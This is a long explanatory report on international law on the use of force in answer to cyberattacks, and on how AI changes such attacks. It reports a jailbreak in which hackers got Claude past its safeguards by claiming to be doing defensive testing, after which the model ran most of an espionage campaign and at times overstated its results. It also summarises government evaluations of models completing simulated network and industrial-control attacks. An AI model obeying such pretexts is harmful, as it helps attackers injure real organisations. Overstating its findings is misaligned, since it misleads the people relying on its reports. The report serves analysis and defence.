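# Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks would cross the thresholds at which states say they may use force

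## When international law lets a state answer a cyberattack with force

A cyberattack uses computer code to disrupt, damage or take over someone else's systems. Most cause losses of money, data or time, but a few could do the kind of damage that bombs do, for instance by opening the gates of a dam. Many governments have therefore declared that they could treat a grave enough cyberattack as an armed attack and answer it with military force. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, AI does a substantial part of the work, from helping human operators to acting without them. The rules on when states may use force do not treat such attacks separately. Whether a state may lawfully respond with force depends on the UN Charter, a 1945 treaty that judges, governments and scholars have since had to apply to cyberattacks.

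### The ban on force and the exception to it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires all members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" against other states. The two main exceptions are military action ordered by the Security Council to restore peace, and self-defense. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", which means that the victim may fight back and other states may help it.

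Neither article names a weapon, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, advised that both apply to any use of force, whatever the means. UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter covers cyber operations, according to *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), Schmitt and Pakkam's survey of government statements. Cuba has been reluctant to speak of self-defense in connection with cyber operations, but nobody now argues that Article 2(4) doesn't apply to them.

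*International Law in Cyberspace* (Koh, 2012), a speech by the US State Department's legal adviser, argues that whether a cyberattack counts as force depends on its consequences. If malicious code breaks a dam and floods the people below, the law should treat it like a bomb that does the same. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every government that has taken up the question looks at effects in a similar way. Cases with no obvious physical equivalent are harder, such as an operation that wrecks a country's banking system without physically damaging anything.

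### Illegal force that falls short of an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids the use of "force" but allows self-defense against an "armed attack", and not every use of force is an armed attack. The leading authority on the difference is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The court rejected this argument. It held that only the "most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and that supplying rebels with weapons does not qualify, although it may still breach the ban on force.

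The Court used "scale and effects" to distinguish grave uses of force from less grave ones. It was considering armed bands that one state sends into another. A raid by such a band counts as an armed attack if its scale and effects would have made the same raid by regular troops an armed attack rather than a "mere frontier incident". The test therefore first concerned who was fighting, and lawyers later applied it to the means used. They did so mainly through the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of cyber law by a group of international experts, which Schmitt edited. The *Tallinn Manual* takes scale to mean the quantity of harm and effects to mean its quality, and treats what a conventional weapon would have done as the natural comparison.

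This test sets out what a government should consider, but not how much harm is enough. The judges named no number of deaths or amount of damage, and Finland's government has since said that nobody can set a precise figure. The manual lists factors that states would probably weigh in deciding whether an operation is a use of force. Severity is the only one that can settle the question by itself; others include how directly the harm followed and how military the operation looked.

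Because of this gap, a state can suffer illegal force and still have no right to respond with force. The Court said this most clearly about third states that want to help, and it declined to settle the full range of responses open to the direct victim. But Schmitt and Pakkam say the prevailing view also limits the victim to non-forcible responses.

The United States holds, as Koh explained, that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defense, and that the other conditions on that right limit its use. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations and called it an outlier. The position is probably more important than the number of states holding it suggests, because the United States holds it. Under the American view, a cyberattack that Switzerland would consider illegal force but not grounds for a military response could justify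 such a response.

### The conditions on a lawful reply

Even in response to a clear armed attack, a state may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that the state has no other effective way to deal with an attack that is under way or imminent. Proportionality limits the amount of force to what the situation requires.

In the Nicaragua case, the United States' claim of self-defense failed the tests of both necessity and proportionality. The International Court of Justice found that the American operations were unnecessary because they began months after the rebels' main offensive in El Salvador had collapsed, when the chief danger had already passed. It also found that mining harbors and attacking oil installations were disproportionate to whatever aid Nicaragua had sent the rebels.

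Timing is also likely to make it hard to justify answering a cyberattack with force. The attack may be over in minutes, while investigators may need weeks to identify the attacker. By then the victim has to point to something that force would still stop, such as an ongoing operation or another on the way. Otherwise a strike starts to look like a reprisal, and the UN declaration the Court drew on in 1986 forbids reprisals by force.

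Article 51 also requires a state that acts in self-defense to report to the Security Council immediately. The Court held that failing to report does not by itself make the action unlawful under customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. It may, however, suggest that the state did not believe its own claim of self-defense. The right of self-defense lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. That limit may have little effect when the accused attacker is a permanent member of the Council. Each permanent member can veto enforcement decisions, and the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain does not apply to them. If Russia or the United States were accused of a cyberattack, it could block the Council from acting, and the victim would keep its right of self-defense.

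None of these conditions requires a state to reply with the same kind of weapon as the attacker. Koh saw no legal requirement to answer a cyber armed attack by cyber means, and the many governments that have addressed the point agree. Proportionality depends on how the force used compares with the force needed to end the attack, and a cyber reply may be unable to end it. The victim may have no way into the attacker's networks, or, as Poland's government has argued, the attacker may depend so little on computers that a right to reply only in kind would be worthless. A kinetic response, meaning physical military force such as a missile strike, is therefore lawful in principle if nothing milder would work. A state under bombardment may also reply with a cyber operation.

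### What a state may do below the threshold

A state injured by something less than an armed attack can still respond in several ways. The mildest are acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but legal, such as protesting, cutting voluntary aid or expelling diplomats. The CCDCOE, a cyber defense research center in Tallinn with ties to NATO, has collected many states' official positions. Estonia's also lists asset freezes and travel bans. According to one national position in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of government policies, a state may use retorsion even if the other side has not broken the law.

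Countermeasures go further. These are acts that would ordinarily be illegal, and the law excuses them because the other state broke the law first. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that lawyers generally regard the right to take them as customary law. A state might suspend its duties under a treaty with the attacker, or disrupt the attacker's computers. A worked example in the Cyber Policy Portal sets out the limits:

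- The measure must target the responsible state and must not amount to force.
- It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- Its purpose must be to bring the other state back into line with its obligations. The Czech Republic expressly rules out retaliation as a ground.

"Sanctions" can be either retorsion or countermeasures, which is one reason the United Nations body that drafted the modern rules on state responsibility called the term imprecise. An embargo is retorsion if the state imposing it has no legal duty to trade with the target, but if a trade treaty binds the two states, the same embargo may be lawful only as a countermeasure.

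The law is also unsettled on whether a victim's allies may take countermeasures. In 1986 the Court reserved them for the direct victim, but Estonia's president argued in 2019 that other states should be able to take them on the victim's behalf. In practice, governments have mostly used safer tools. *Fighting cyber attacks with sanctions* (2023) lists sanctions, diplomatic expulsions and criminal indictments among the usual responses, and describes openly announced "hacking back" as rare.

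### Permission, declaration and choice

Arguments about cyberattacks and war often confuse what the law permits, what a government has declared and what it would choose to do. Article 51 gives states a right to use force in self-defence but does not oblige them to use it. A declared threshold is a public statement of which cyberattacks a state or alliance could answer with force. It may be meant to deter an enemy as much as to state the law, and it may be deliberately vague. Neither the law nor the declaration settles what ministers would do after an actual attack. Germany's government is unusually candid about this. In its position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, it calls the judgment that an attack is grave enough "a political decision taken in the framework of international law". France observed in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

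Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO's mutual defense clause, the allies agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (updated in 2025), the duty to help arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective action. Significant cyberattacks may qualify. But each ally must take only "such action as it deems necessary", so it can choose not to use armed force even when the law permits it. The alliance has invoked the clause once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when the allies agreed to help in ways that included sharing intelligence, granting overflight rights and sending radar aircraft to patrol American skies.

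NATO has chosen not to define exactly when a cyberattack would trigger a collective response. ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list* quotes NATO official Jamie Shea as saying in 2014 that "we don't say exactly which circumstances" would trigger one.

### From a flooded valley to a military reply

Suppose an AI agent working for a group of hackers breaks into a dam's control system and opens its gates. The flood drowns forty people and destroys several hundred houses. This case resembles one of Koh's examples of a cyber use of force. Whether the victim state could lawfully respond with force depends on five questions.

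**Effects.** Officials first have to establish what happened and that hostile code, not a faulty valve, caused it. They can infer little about the harm from the method of attack. In April 2025, hackers opened a floodgate at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing 500 liters of water a second for four hours. No one was hurt, Adomaitis and Fouché reported in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Water Power Magazine reported that the river was far below flood capacity and that the dam mainly served fish farming.

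**Comparison with the threshold.** The government then asks how it would classify the same damage from a bomb. Forty deaths and a ruined town would very probably count as an armed attack, even for states that distinguish armed attacks from lesser uses of force. Bremanger would fall far short. It makes no difference at this step that an AI agent carried out the intrusion, because the scale-and-effects test is about consequences.

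A state responding to a cyberattack has to find out who did it, and usually has to persuade others. The head of Norway's security police publicly blamed Russian hackers for a cyberattack about four months after it happened. Russia's embassy called the accusation unfounded.

**Responsibility.** Even when the hackers have been identified, a state may not be legally responsible for their attack. The Norwegian police chief spoke of "pro-Russian cyber actors", which could describe government agents or freelance sympathizers. As Koh noted, a state is responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If the hackers in the invented case acted alone, Germany says the victim would still have a right of self-defense, while Brazil says it would not. If a state ordered them only to map the dam's network, and the AI agent opened the gates without being told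 to, it is hard to say whether that state would be legally responsible for the opening.

If the evidence supports every earlier step, the victim state has a legal case for force, provided that force is still necessary. That might depend on whether the same hackers have access to other dams. The state's leaders must still decide whether to strike, at what target, with which allies and at what risk of a wider war. They could lawfully settle for sanctions. If any earlier step fails, the state has no legal case for a strike, though a government that had already made up its mind could still launch one.

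## What states have said would count as an armed attack

The UN Charter does not define "armed attack", so the closest thing to a list of criteria is what governments have published about how they interpret the term. Most have done so in a national position, a document or official speech on how international law applies to cyber operations. Khotcholava (2026) reported in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states had published one. The African Union adopted a common position on behalf of its 55 members in January 2024, so more than 37 governments have a stated view, but many still have none.

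It is unclear how much legal weight these documents carry. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* describes a study recommending that governments reduce this uncertainty. Schmitt and Pakkam treat the documents as evidence of what states accept as binding, and think that agreement among states could in time settle the meaning of the Charter's terms.

CCDCOE's collection quotes 22 governments on self-defense, and none of the passages mentions AI. This probably matters little, because nearly all the governments' criteria concern an attack's effects. The table compares eight of these governments and NATO on three kinds of effect. NATO's row comes from its military doctrine for cyberspace. A dash means neither CCDCOE's collection nor Schmitt and Pakkam's survey quotes a statement on the point.

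| | Death, injury and physical destruction | Infrastructure that fails without physical damage | Economic damage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life or considerable physical damage | Can count if it paralyzes much of the country; limited or reversible effects may not | "Considerable" damage can count |
| Germany (2021) | Destruction, injury and death, including indirect deaths | Can count, as Schmitt and Pakkam read it | — |
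| Denmark (2023) | Serious injury or death, or significant physical damage | Its power-station example involves serious physical damage | May be a use of force |
| Finland (2020) | Death, injury or substantial material damage | Not enough without one of those | Open question |
| Estonia (2019, 2021) | Injury, death, damage or destruction | Can count, as Schmitt and Pakkam read it | — |
| Australia (2020) | Damage equivalent to a traditional armed attack | Can count, as Schmitt and Pakkam read it | — |
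| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | Death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack | Attacks on essential medical services might count | — |
| United States (2012–2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | — | — |
| NATO (2020) | Effects like those of a physical armed attack | Loss of function is one factor | — |

### Death, injury and physical destruction

Governments agree most about attacks that kill people or destroy property, and they tend to choose the same examples. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that if it would be illegal to bomb an air traffic control tower and bring down airliners, it must also be illegal to disable the tower's computers with the same result. Denmark also gives the example of air traffic control, and New Zealand describes an attack that stops the cooling of a nuclear reactor and causes serious damage and loss of life. The US Defense Department's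 *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015 and updated in 2023, gives three examples of likely uses of force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash.

States' wording differs more for smaller attacks. Denmark requires serious injury or death, or significant physical damage. Poland refers to "property of significant value", and Switzerland to extensive material damage. Estonia says that operations causing injury, death, damage or destruction "could amount to an armed attack", without specifying how severe the harm must be. An attack that burned out one transformer and injured an engineer might fit Estonia's wording, although Estonia also compares the effects with those of a kinetic attack. That attack would almost certainly not meet Switzerland's threshold.

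In judging whether a cyberattack is an armed attack, Germany counts death and injury "including as an indirect effect". This could matter a great deal, because a cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital would mostly kill people indirectly. For example, an attack might disable a hospital's server and force it to turn ambulances away, and a patient might die on the longer drive. Germany does not say how indirect the effect can be. In judging whether an act was a use of force, Australia and New Zealand similarly include consequences that the attacker could reasonably have expected.

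### Infrastructure that stops working

Cyberattacks are more likely to stop a system from working than to break it physically. An attack could, for example, black out a capital city for ten days without damaging equipment or killing anyone. Singapore has said that a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack even without physical harm. Italy's description of an armed attack includes disruption to the functioning of critical infrastructure, and Norway's includes operations that severely disable it. Ireland thinks an armed attack without physical harm is conceivable but expects cyber operations to reach the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

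Finland and Switzerland would apparently not treat a cyberattack with only non-material consequences as an armed attack, since both require harm to people or substantial damage to objects. The Netherlands observed in 2019 that states had reached no consensus on whether such an attack qualifies when its consequences are very serious.

In practice the two camps may disagree less than they appear to. A ten-day blackout in a large city would very probably kill some people because heating or medical equipment failed. A government that counts indirect deaths could then conclude that the threshold had been met without deciding whether loss of function alone is enough.

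How long the failure lasts also matters. France says a use of force might not count as an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. The legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam cite, have proposed a test for attacks that cause no immediate physical harm. Such an attack would have to prevent the state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or clearly aim to do so, and be hard to reverse. It would also have to come from a state or an organized armed group. An attack on files that a ministry could restore from backups over a weekend would not meet this test.

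Estonia's president said in 2019 that harmful effects become easier to cause as societies digitize. If so, an operation that would only be a nuisance to a country that still keeps paper records could be an armed attack on one that runs its public services online.

### Economic damage

France is the only state that has clearly said economic harm by itself can amount to an armed attack, according to Schmitt and Pakkam. Its defense ministry wrote in 2019 that a cyberattack could qualify if it caused "substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage". The word "or" supports their reading, but the ministry's examples are failures of critical infrastructure, with consequences such as national paralysis, ecological disasters and "numerous victims". It gives no example of an attack that caused only financial losses.

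Finland has left open whether the collapse of a state's financial system should be equated with an armed attack, saying that the question "merits further consideration". Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway accept that an operation with severe economic effects might be an illegal use of force, which is a lower threshold than an armed attack. Norway gives sabotage of a country's banking system as one example. None of the three countries' statements establishes that the victim could respond with force.

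One argument against the French position is that when states adopted the Charter, they understood that economic measures fell outside even the ban on force. A trade embargo is not usually treated as an attack, even though it can ruin an economy. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, doubted that purely financial losses could justify force in self-defense, but thought the case for it would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

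No state has ruled out the possibility, and officials in many countries privately share France's concern, according to one of the survey's two authors. More governments would therefore probably make the French argument after a disaster than have made it so far.

### Harm to military capability

Fewer governments discuss attacks that weaken their armed forces without hurting anyone. France says penetrating military systems to compromise its defenses could be a use of force, even without physical damage. Iran's general staff extends the ban on force to operations that affect vital infrastructure, "including defensive infrastructures". The American manual suggests that crippling a military's logistics, and so its ability to keep fighting, might also be a use of force. Some nuclear-armed states have separate policies on interference with their nuclear forces.

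Here the legal consequence depends heavily on which state is the victim. In France's view, an intrusion that disabled its supply computers might entitle it only to countermeasures that don't involve force. The United States could claim self-defense if it suffered the same intrusion and judged it an illegal use of force.

### The American view that there is no gap

The United States does not require a use of force to reach a particular level of gravity to count as an armed attack. In its 2021 statement to the UN, it combined the two terms as "use of force/armed attack" when describing the effects that would probably qualify.

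In his 2012 speech, Koh said there was "no threshold for a use of deadly force to qualify" as an armed attack, which is slightly narrower than summaries of the speech suggest. Sabotaging a bank is not obviously a use of deadly force, so under the American view, not every operation on Norway's list would automatically be grounds for a military response.

The view would appeal to a victim state because it could respond in self-defence to a small illegal use of force without waiting for a larger one. The main objection is that this makes escalation easier. Finland argues that the Charter's purpose is to prevent armed conflict from escalating, and that states should therefore preserve the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack.

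In its 2021 statement, the United States says that force must still be necessary and that governments should first consider whether passive cyber defenses, or active ones short of force, would be enough. Many small attacks would then not justify a missile strike, because blocking a connection or repairing the software would end them. This requirement limits the use of force, but it depends on the victim's judgment in the first hours or days of a crisis.

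### How governments judge the unclear cases

The *Tallinn Manual*'s factors are meant mainly for operations that do no obvious physical damage, where its experts could find no definite rule. The experts built on work that Schmitt had published in the late 1990s, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition, kept their list with no significant change:

- **Severity:** how much harm the operation does to people and property.
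- **Immediacy:** how soon the effects appear.
- **Directness:** how closely the harm follows from the operation.
- **Invasiveness:** how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems.
- **Measurability:** how well the victim can quantify the effects.
- **Presumptive legitimacy:** whether the law normally allows acts of that kind, as it does economic sanctions.
- **Military character:** how closely the operation is connected with military activity.
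- **State involvement:** how large a part a state played in it.

The experts also mentioned the political situation, the nature of the target, the attacker's identity and record, and whether the operation might lead to military force. The factors can conflict. For example, Schmitt and Pakkam think other states would be unlikely to call a highly invasive operation a use of force if it only made a service temporarily unavailable. But they think states might apply the term to a crippling attack on a national economy, even though economic sanctions are presumptively lawful.

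The manual's experts did not say whether the factors for judging a use of force also apply to armed attacks. Norway, the United States and NATO have since used them for both. NATO's doctrine counts interference with critical infrastructure and the reversibility of the effects among its factors. The African Union judges an attack's scale by its duration, its targets and their locations, and the weapons used, and judges its effects by the extent of the damage. Governments choose different factors and add their own, and they have not agreed on how much weight to give each one.

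The United States also considers the attacker's intent, which it admits may be hard to determine. Intent is one of the few factors where using AI could change the assessment, because the people who launched an AI agent may not have intended what it did.

### What China and Russia have accepted

China and Russia are not among the 22 governments that CCDCOE quotes, but they have accepted more general statements. Both took part in the UN expert groups that agreed the Charter covers cyber operations. The groups' 2021 report also refers to the "inherent right of States to take measures" that the Charter recognizes.

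Schmitt and Pakkam point out that "inherent" appears only once in the Charter, in Article 51, and conclude that the report must mean self-defense. Their argument is persuasive, although the report's wording also allowed governments to agree without using the term "self-defense". The agreement is so general that other states still can't tell from it whether China or Russia would consider a long blackout or a failed banking system an armed attack.

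Iran was more specific in 2020, when its general staff said it reserved the right of self-defense if a cyber operation against vital infrastructure were as grave as a conventional armed attack. That is close to the test that Germany and Australia use, even though Iran is an adversary of the West.

### Why no government gives a figure

None of the state positions that CCDCOE quotes sets a specific number of deaths or amount of financial loss as the threshold for an armed attack. One reason is that the Nicaragua judgment left the law without such a figure.

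A fixed number of deaths would also produce odd results as a threshold. Israel gives the example of hackers who program a railroad's controls so that trains collide. If such a crash killed thirty passengers, the government might well consider it an armed attack. It might not if thirty patients died over several months because a criminal group's software had slowed down hospitals across the country. Germany says that the decision depends on the strategic context and on effects outside cyberspace as well as on technical information. A threshold set in money would be even harder to apply, since early estimates of a cyberattack's damage may be badly wrong.

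Governments also have reasons not to publish a numerical threshold. It would put pressure on ministers to respond whenever an attack exceeded it, and other states could apply it to that government's own cyber operations. Even without a number, Germany says that the judgment of whether an attack crosses the threshold is not left to the victim's discretion. It calls the judgment political but says the victim must explain it comprehensibly to the Security Council.

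### Vagueness as a deterrent

At their 2023 summit, the NATO allies declared that a single cyber activity, or several together, could amount to an armed attack and lead them to invoke Article 5 "on a case-by-case basis". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, defended this deliberate vagueness at an event in Iowa in September 2026 (NATO, 2026).

NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said the wording of Article 5 was deliberately vague in order to confuse adversaries, according to *Марк Рютте указал на намеренно размытую формулировку Пятой статьи Устава НАТО*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. He also said that NATO would never say directly whether it had activated the article, and that it could respond out of public view to hybrid attacks, which are hostile acts such as sabotage that stop short of open war. A Ukrainian account of the event, BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти,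 чи буде активовано статтю 5 у разі гібридної атаки*, adds that he declined to say whether Article 5 would apply to an attack that was not overt.

The best argument for keeping the threshold vague is that a precise one would show an attacker how much harm it could do without provoking a military response. If NATO announced that it would respond to a cyberattack that killed fifty people, a hostile government might plan one that would kill twenty. Vagueness also lets the allies stay out of a war they don't want without breaking a public promise, and 32 governments can presumably agree on a loose formula more easily than on a number.

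Vagueness also carries risks. An attacker that doesn't know where the threshold is may cross it by accident, and one that thinks the allies don't know either may not take the threat of a response seriously. Other states find it harder to tell a genuine claim of self-defense from a pretext. Brazil's government worries that uncertainty about who carried out a cyberattack could hide abuses of the right of self-defense and lead to persistent small-scale military action by individual states. A vague threshold makes this worse, because outsiders can't easily check either who carried out the attack or whether it was grave enough.

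The evidence does not settle which side is right. In July 2026 NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* called Russia's malicious cyber activities "persistent" and a threat to the allies' security. On December 1 a senior NATO official told reporters that Russia had decided to escalate its hybrid operations, which could be grounds for Article 5 if they crossed a critical line, according to BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО*. Vagueness about the threshold has not stopped the smaller attacks. It may have discouraged larger ones, but Russia could also have held back because everyone already knows that a cyberattack with mass casualties could bring a military response. Most of the uncertainty concerns blackouts and economic damage. Governments could reduce it without giving a figure by naming the kinds of harm they would count,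 as France has done.

Keeping the response itself secret is harder to reconcile with the duty to report self-defense to the Security Council. NATO could keep quiet about a reply below the level of force, such as a minor cyber operation, but its members could not lawfully conceal a missile strike or a cyberattack with similar effects.

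## What AI changes in a cyberattack

Governments judge a cyberattack mainly by its effects, so AI makes an attack more likely to cross the declared thresholds only if it changes how much harm attackers can do, how fast, or to how many targets. An attack that does physical harm usually goes through five stages. In the invented dam case, the hackers would have to find a weakness in the operator's computers, get in, spread from the first machine to others, reach the controllers that move the gates, and open the gates when the water could drown someone. There is good evidence that AI helps with the first three stages, but less evidence that it helps with the fourth. None of the best-documented AI-enabled attacks is known to have broken a machine or hurt anyone.

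### Finding a weakness and getting in

A Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used an AI tool named Artex against hundreds of organizations, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026). In some cases the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems, roughly the control an administrator has, less than three hours after choosing the target. People still chose the targets, set the goals and supervised. Artex linked the steps between choosing a target and gaining access, and repeated them across organizations using techniques defenders already knew.

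Tools like this are also easy to obtain. A Chinese engineer released Artex in 2026, originally to help organizations defend themselves, and closed its source code on October 8. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). Many of those copies presumably belong to defenders or curious people, but nobody can take back the rest.

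It is harder to tell how often AI finds previously unknown weaknesses. Amazon reported in November 2026 that Chinese hackers had allegedly used another tool, Cairn, to discover one while breaking into universities in Asia. Most intruders probably don't need such discoveries, since weakly protected accounts and unpatched software remain common ways in.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). CISA thinks the tools leave hackers' tactics unchanged but let them attack more organizations in more ways. The FBI adds that Artex lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once. Firms that help victims recover told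 Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That fits CISA's account, although the figures don't separate AI-enabled attacks from ordinary ones.

### Spreading through a network

The most detailed public account of an AI-enabled campaign is still *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) by Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity company. Claude then carried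 out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. If the hackers were limited by their own time, handing over that much work would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations, but it would not make any one of them more harmful. Only a handful of the campaign's intrusions succeeded, and people had to check Claude's results because it sometimes overstated what it had found or reported passwords that didn't work.

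Controlled tests give a better idea of what models can do without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and counts how often a model completes an entire attack. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. In results from May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The attack has 32 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the models had to carry out a long plan without a person to correct them.

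These networks were small, and the model started with access to them. They also lacked active defenders, as AISI acknowledges, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can spread through an undefended network unaided, but not how it would fare against a bank with a competent security team. But the tests are more than six months old. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling over a period of months, so today's models can probably do more.

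Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company can watch for misuse or cut off the user, as Anthropic did. These models are not far behind the best closed ones. In AISI's 2025 tests, they trailed by six to ten months, and AISI later found smaller gaps. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, however, the open-weight model Kimi K3 still did worse on cyber tasks than the leading American closed models.

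Intruders have recently used AI against governments. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies found a breach in a system that analyzes public information. People familiar with the matter believed the hackers had used Artex. The breach exposed unclassified data, and an official said it had not disrupted any critical capability.

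Canada detected a breach of its export-permit system on November 25 and restored the system three days later, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026). The system handles permits for goods including nuclear reactors. Foreign minister Anita Anand said the hackers had apparently used AI tools, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). She said the breach involved about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

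The link to AI is tentative in both cases. It rests on anonymous sources in one, and the source for the other qualifies it with "apparently". The known results were stolen or exposed data and a short interruption of service. No government's published criteria would treat these as an armed attack, even if AI did nearly all the work.

### Reaching industrial equipment

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and valves. Many sites use programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage generally has to reach devices like these, often by breaking into the office network first.

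In August 2026, five American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written tools against industrial controllers in the United States. The targets were mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, according to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies wrote that AI had "dramatically" reduced the skill and time such tools require. They judged that the hackers were studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. They said equipment damage and safety incidents were possible but reported none.

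Attackers could reach some of the controllers directly from the internet. At those sites they can skip much of the work of getting into an office network and spreading through it, so the 32-step corporate exercise may overstate how hard it is to reach the controllers.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, called the activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and said that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done" (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026). That is plausible if the attacker only wants to stop a pump, but much less so if the aim is to destroy the pump or poison the water, because that takes knowledge of the particular plant.

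AISI has also tested this stage, using a range called "Cooling Tower" that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, an earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer parts. A month later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

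Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 30%, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But that assumes failed attempts go unnoticed. At a real plant, the first failure might alert the staff, who could then disconnect the controller.

### Why getting in is not the same as breaking a machine

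Breaking a machine is harder than stealing a file, which requires only access to the file. The attacker has to push a physical process into a dangerous state and keep it there long enough to do damage, and several obstacles make this difficult.

Two water plants may program identical controllers differently, so that the same command starts a fan in one and shuts a main valve in the other. An intruder may see only a list of numbers, with nothing to indicate which one is a pressure or what pressure would burst the pipe. An attacker who changes values at random may well stop the plant but is unlikely to destroy it.

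Many dangerous processes also have safety systems separate from the controls that run them day to day. Some are digital and shut the process down when a reading goes out of range. Others are mechanical, like a relief valve that a spring holds closed until the pressure gets too high, and code cannot stop that valve from opening. When hackers reached the digital safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, the plant shut down instead of exploding.

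People can often take over by hand. After hackers cut power to parts of western Ukraine in December 2015, the utilities sent crews to the substations and restored supply within hours. Sometimes the surroundings make the attack harmless. At Bremanger, the hackers opened the floodgate, but the river had plenty of room for the water.

AI has clearly weakened one of these obstacles, the need for general expertise in industrial equipment. It has probably begun to weaken the need for knowledge of the site. Google has found that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyze stolen information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). A model that can sort stolen emails could presumably also sort stolen plant drawings and manuals. The attacker would still have no copy of the plant to practice on, and drawings are often out of date.

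Mechanical protection works as well as it did before AI, but the protection from digital safety systems varies. The American agencies listed some safety controllers among the devices under threat and warned that intruders might tamper with emergency shutdown systems. A safety system that is on the same network as the ordinary controls and has the same weaknesses is not independent of them.

Operating by hand also still works, but only with enough people. A utility that can send crews to three substations may not be able to send them to sixty. AI could therefore defeat this safeguard by helping attackers hit more substations at once, even if the attack on each one is no more sophisticated. The number of substations hit may matter more to whether an attack crosses a threshold than a model's skill with a particular controller, because the same intrusion can lead to a blackout that crews fix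 by evening or one that lasts ten days.

### What defenders gain

Defenders have the same models, and an attack does less harm if they catch it early or repair the damage quickly. AISI tried several models on its own live systems, and the models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed. The most capable ones combined several flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws. Having the models read source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, so engineers had to spend time working out which reports were right.

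NATO's defenders also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems (Konkel and DiMolfetta, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, 2026). The British government has begun testing leading models in its departments' cyber defense, partly because simulations show only some of how the models perform in practice (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026). Attackers' scores on simulated networks are likewise a limited guide to their performance on real ones.

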